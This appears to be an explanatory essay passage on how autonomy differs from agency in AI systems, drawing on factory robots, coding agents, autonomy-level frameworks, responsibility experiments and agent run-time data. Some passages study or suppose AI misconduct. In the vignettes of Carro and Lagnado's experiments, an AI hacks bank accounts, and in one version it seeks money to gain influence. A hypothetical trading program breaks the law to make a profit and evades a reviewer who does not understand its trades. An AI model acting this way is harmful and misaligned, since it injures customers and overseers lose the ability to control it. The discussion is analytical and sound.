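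Even a machine that switched to glue might not have worked out the idea for itself, because a programmer could have written the rule "if the gun breaks, use the glue dispenser". A machine without that rule might find the same solution and behave identically in the test. Underspecification, the characteristic of agency that matters most here, depends on what people told the machine beforehand, so an observer needs to know how its designers built or trained it as well as what it does.

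Some researchers look inside the system for the same reason. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that people who infer agency only from behaviour risk mistaking an imitation for a real agent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether one can consistently interpret a system's physical states as beliefs about things it cannot observe directly, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal.

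A learned controller is not as easy to read as the blind arm's program. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought it was too early for research on the internal workings of neural networks to replace tests of behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches by decoding a language model's internal map of a simulated grid and checking whether the model's moves make sense according to that map. A model that misses its target may still be pursuing it sensibly, but with an inaccurate map.

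## AI agents with and without a human operator

A factory robot can have a lot of autonomy and little agency. If the two properties are separate, a system should also be able to find its own means to a goal while a person stays closely involved. Some AI agents work this way. An AI agent is software that lets an AI model act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why a website has become slow. Without being told how to find the fault, the agent chooses which logs to read, forms a guess about the cause and writes a change to the code. It has little autonomy, however, because it waits for the programmer's approval before it runs each command.

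Some software is like the welding robot. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes systems that execute a policy from systems that generate one. Its example of the first kind is a Kubernetes operator, which is a program despite its name. The program watches a cluster of computers and applies a known sequence of corrections whenever the cluster drifts from its specified state. It needs no supervision, but its developer fixed its policy before deployment. The agent working on the website generates its policy, because its course of action did not exist until the programmer described the problem.

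### One agent at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. To illustrate this, they keep the model, its tools, the computer it works on and the user's request the same throughout. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Only the user's role changes:

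1. As an operator, the user plans and does the work. The agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, divides the tasks with it and can take over its share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions about which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. The agent does the planning and the work.
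4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of what the agent is doing and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than it does for factory robots. Anyone in the first four roles directs the agent or steps in while it runs. ISO's definition covers people who start, monitor and stop a machine, so even the observer is an operator by that definition.

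The agent has the same abilities at every level, but at the first level the user does the planning, so the agent has little opportunity to find its own means. A user who only approves or rejects the agent's proposals reduces its autonomy but leaves it most of the choice of means, while a user who dictates the steps also reduces the agency it exercises. The website agent is therefore a better example of agency without autonomy than an agent at the first level. Even requiring approval slightly reduces an agent's agency by the standard of Chan and colleagues, because its actions then affect the world less directly.

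An operator's approval can be a formality that gives them little control over the agent. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve actions without much thought. They compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a simple approval to do the same, and conclude that the two pose similar risks.

Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an intention is any impetus for action. In practice they tie agency mostly to tools, so they attribute less agency to an unsupervised calculator agent than to a well-equipped agent that keeps asking its user for feedback.

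This differs from the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues use. A welding arm that can swap its gun for a gripper or a glue nozzle has more tools, but it has no more freedom over how it does its work if its program fixes when it uses each one. A capable planning program on a computer with no network connection has almost no tools, but it may design an entire car by itself. Tools affect whether a system can carry out an intention, but they are much weaker evidence that it can form one.

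### Measuring how much help an agent needs

The usual tests of AI agents measure how many tasks an agent completes, so they do not show how much human involvement it needs. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a user stands by to help:

1. The evaluators choose a set of tasks and a success rate, T, that the agent has to reach. They run the agent alone, and if it reaches T, they place it at level 5.
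2. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If that is not enough, the user gives feedback, as at level 3, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches T.
3. The evaluators use a record of the user's involvement to assign the level.

Suppose the required success rate, T, is 80 per cent. An agent that completes 55 per cent of the tasks alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with feedback is at level 3. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds of testing, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect and adjusting. The standby user can be another AI agent.

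The procedure is a useful measure of the least help an agent needs for a given job, but that is not quite what Feng and colleagues set out to measure. They define autonomy as a design decision that is independent of capability, but if the evaluators chose easier tasks, the same agent might reach 80 per cent alone and move up to level 5 with no change to its design. Level 5 is also supposed to be for agents that cannot take the user's input, whereas the test would put any agent there that succeeds without it. The result is closer to a count of interventions in a robot cell, and a welding arm might do very well if every task were welding a clamped frame.

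### Autonomy as a component of agency

Others treat autonomy as part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent by four properties and grade each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy (A) is the capacity to act without external direction or control. At A.0 a system acts only as its principal dictates, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.
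- Efficacy (E) is the ability to perceive and change an environment. The score depends on how much the system can change and on whether its environment is simulated, physical, or one it can affect only through people. A system that only observes gets E.0, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment gets E.5.
- Goal complexity (GC) runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. A system at GC.4 can break a goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another.
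- Generality (G) runs from no ability in any domain to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The first three rows of the table give Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores. The others are rough estimates on the same scales.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
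| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Welding arm with taught positions | A.1 or A.4 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Coding agent that needs approval for each command | A.2 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| The same coding agent with approvals switched off | A.4 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |

The welding arm gets E.3 because it has limited control over a physical environment. Its goal complexity is minimal at best. If it does not count as pursuing a goal, its score is GC.0, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would say it isn't an agent.

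The welding arm's autonomy is harder to score. At A.1 a system carries out a single automated task, and at A.4 it performs all tasks independently "in certain circumstances". An arm that only welds, and can do so whenever the part is in the clamps, fits both descriptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale from the levels of driving automation, where "all tasks" means everything involved in driving, so it does not work well for a machine with one job. They would probably choose A.1, because they associate that grade with predictable actions within narrow limits. The arm would then not be highly autonomous, whereas at A.4 it would be as autonomous as a self-driving car but have far less complex goals, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues claim about factory robots.

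Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also treat autonomy as a component of agency, the last of seven. The first six are the capacities to represent the environment, pursue goals, assign expected values to actions, decide, plan and learn, and autonomy is the capacity to exercise them without outside control. On this account, running without an operator adds little to the agency of a blind welding arm, because the arm has hardly any of the other capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks for dust has enough of these capacities for Chai and Railton to accept it as an agent with a low "profile".

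The disagreement with Feng and colleagues is mainly about how to describe the coding agent once its user switches approvals off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would say that it has become more of an agent, and Feng and colleagues would say that it has only become more autonomous, but both sides would expect the same behaviour from it. Someone who treats autonomy as a component of agency can still vary it separately, as in the last two rows of the table, which differ only in autonomy.

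### How people assign responsibility

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of experiments on whether people hold an AI system more responsible when it decides more for itself. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

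In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user tells the AI only to make money, and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal, after inferring that money would increase its influence.

| Who decides | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
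|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. But the AI does the hacking itself in every version, so the versions differ mainly in how much people specified beforehand. That difference is closer to agency than to operational autonomy. The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to how far people saw it as the cause.

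The choice of means may not explain the whole shift, because the user's conduct also changes. Only the first user asks for a crime. A version in which the user asks for stolen money but leaves the method to the AI would help separate the two explanations.

Other experiments in the series changed the roles. When the AI gave the orders and a human did the hacking, participants rated the human as the greater cause, even if the AI had specified both the goal and the means. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI. In another version, the AI's developer had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and held the user less responsible, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In a factory, the closest counterparts to the developer are the integrator and the programmer, who also make their decisions long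 before anything goes wrong.

The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants held the tool more responsible than the model, rating it 78 as a cause compared with 69, perhaps because the tool was closer to the loss. These are reactions to invented stories, and courts may reason differently.

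### Task length and running time

People often measure progress in AI agents in hours, which makes it easy to confuse the difficulty of a task with the time an agent runs alone. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated a "time horizon" of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR records how long people take over each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

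The model itself might finish such a task in one hour or in 40. It works without help on every task, including those that take a person only a few minutes, so a longer horizon does not mean that it has gained operational autonomy. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unattended work. A plant would not leave a welding cell alone overnight if half its welds failed. The estimates can also be very uncertain. Lee notes that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the models' abilities are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

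Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using task lengths of this kind to estimate goal complexity, which seems a better interpretation. Longer tasks usually involve more steps that nobody has spelled out. But Witkin quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to make the tasks less open-ended. The goal has to be precise enough for a computer to check, even if the model chooses the method. Proving a theorem meets this requirement, but designing a good test does not. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. A time horizon may therefore measure how well a model finds means to a goal much better than how well it interprets a vague request.

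Data on how long agents run come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the longest runs are probably longer now. Running time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

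OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

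The horizon is much shorter if an agent has to be reliable on everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's 12 hours, because the success rate is different and experts may do their own work much faster than the people METR tests.

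The total running time of a group of agents also doesn't show how long any one of them went without help. Infobae reports that each OpenAI researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. If a working day is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of work in 24, which is possible only because several agents run at once.

### Whether autonomy and agency rise together

A factory robot arm can run unattended for days by repeating itself because people have removed most of the surprises from its cell beforehand. A coding agent with a loosely specified task has no such protection. It may find that a file is missing or that a test fails for an unrelated reason, and it then has to find another way or stop and ask. Long unsupervised runs in unpredictable surroundings therefore seem to require agency.

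In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks that customers gave its models, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise differently. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had used it 750 times.

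But giving an agent more freedom to choose its methods can also lead to more contact with people. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which a welding arm without sensors never has to do. Experienced users were more likely than new users to let it work without approving each step, and to intervene when something went wrong. They interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

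Agents also do routine work with very little supervision. Anthropic had Claude rate individual actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, and automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, among the highest scores. At OpenAI, agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Watching a process for signs of trouble probably requires less invention than writing software does. If so, some of the most autonomous AI agents resemble factory robots in this respect.

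Autonomy and agency most likely rise together because both depend on capability. A better model more often works out for itself how to reach a goal and needs less help, so its users supervise it less. A developer can still change a model's autonomy without changing its agency, using one setting. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, and switching this off does not change what the model can work out.

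Neither autonomy nor agency has an obvious point at which a tool becomes an autonomous agent. For example, a bank might instruct a trading program to make a profit with a fixed sum, and the program might discover that it can do so by buying shares just before the bank's customers do, which is illegal. The program could accurately be called either an agent that found its own means or a tool with careless instructions. Whether a system followed orders does not settle the question either, because an AI system that chooses its own goals when told to has obeyed exactly, yet is about as self-directed as a machine could be.

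This is a good argument against sorting systems into agents and tools, and against assuming that a system is safe because it is classed as a tool. It does not make autonomy and agency the same property, since two properties can both come in degrees and still vary independently. For example, the bank could appoint someone to review the program's trades every evening. If the reviewer did not understand the reasoning behind the trades, the program would have an operator but almost as much freedom as before to find another illegal method.
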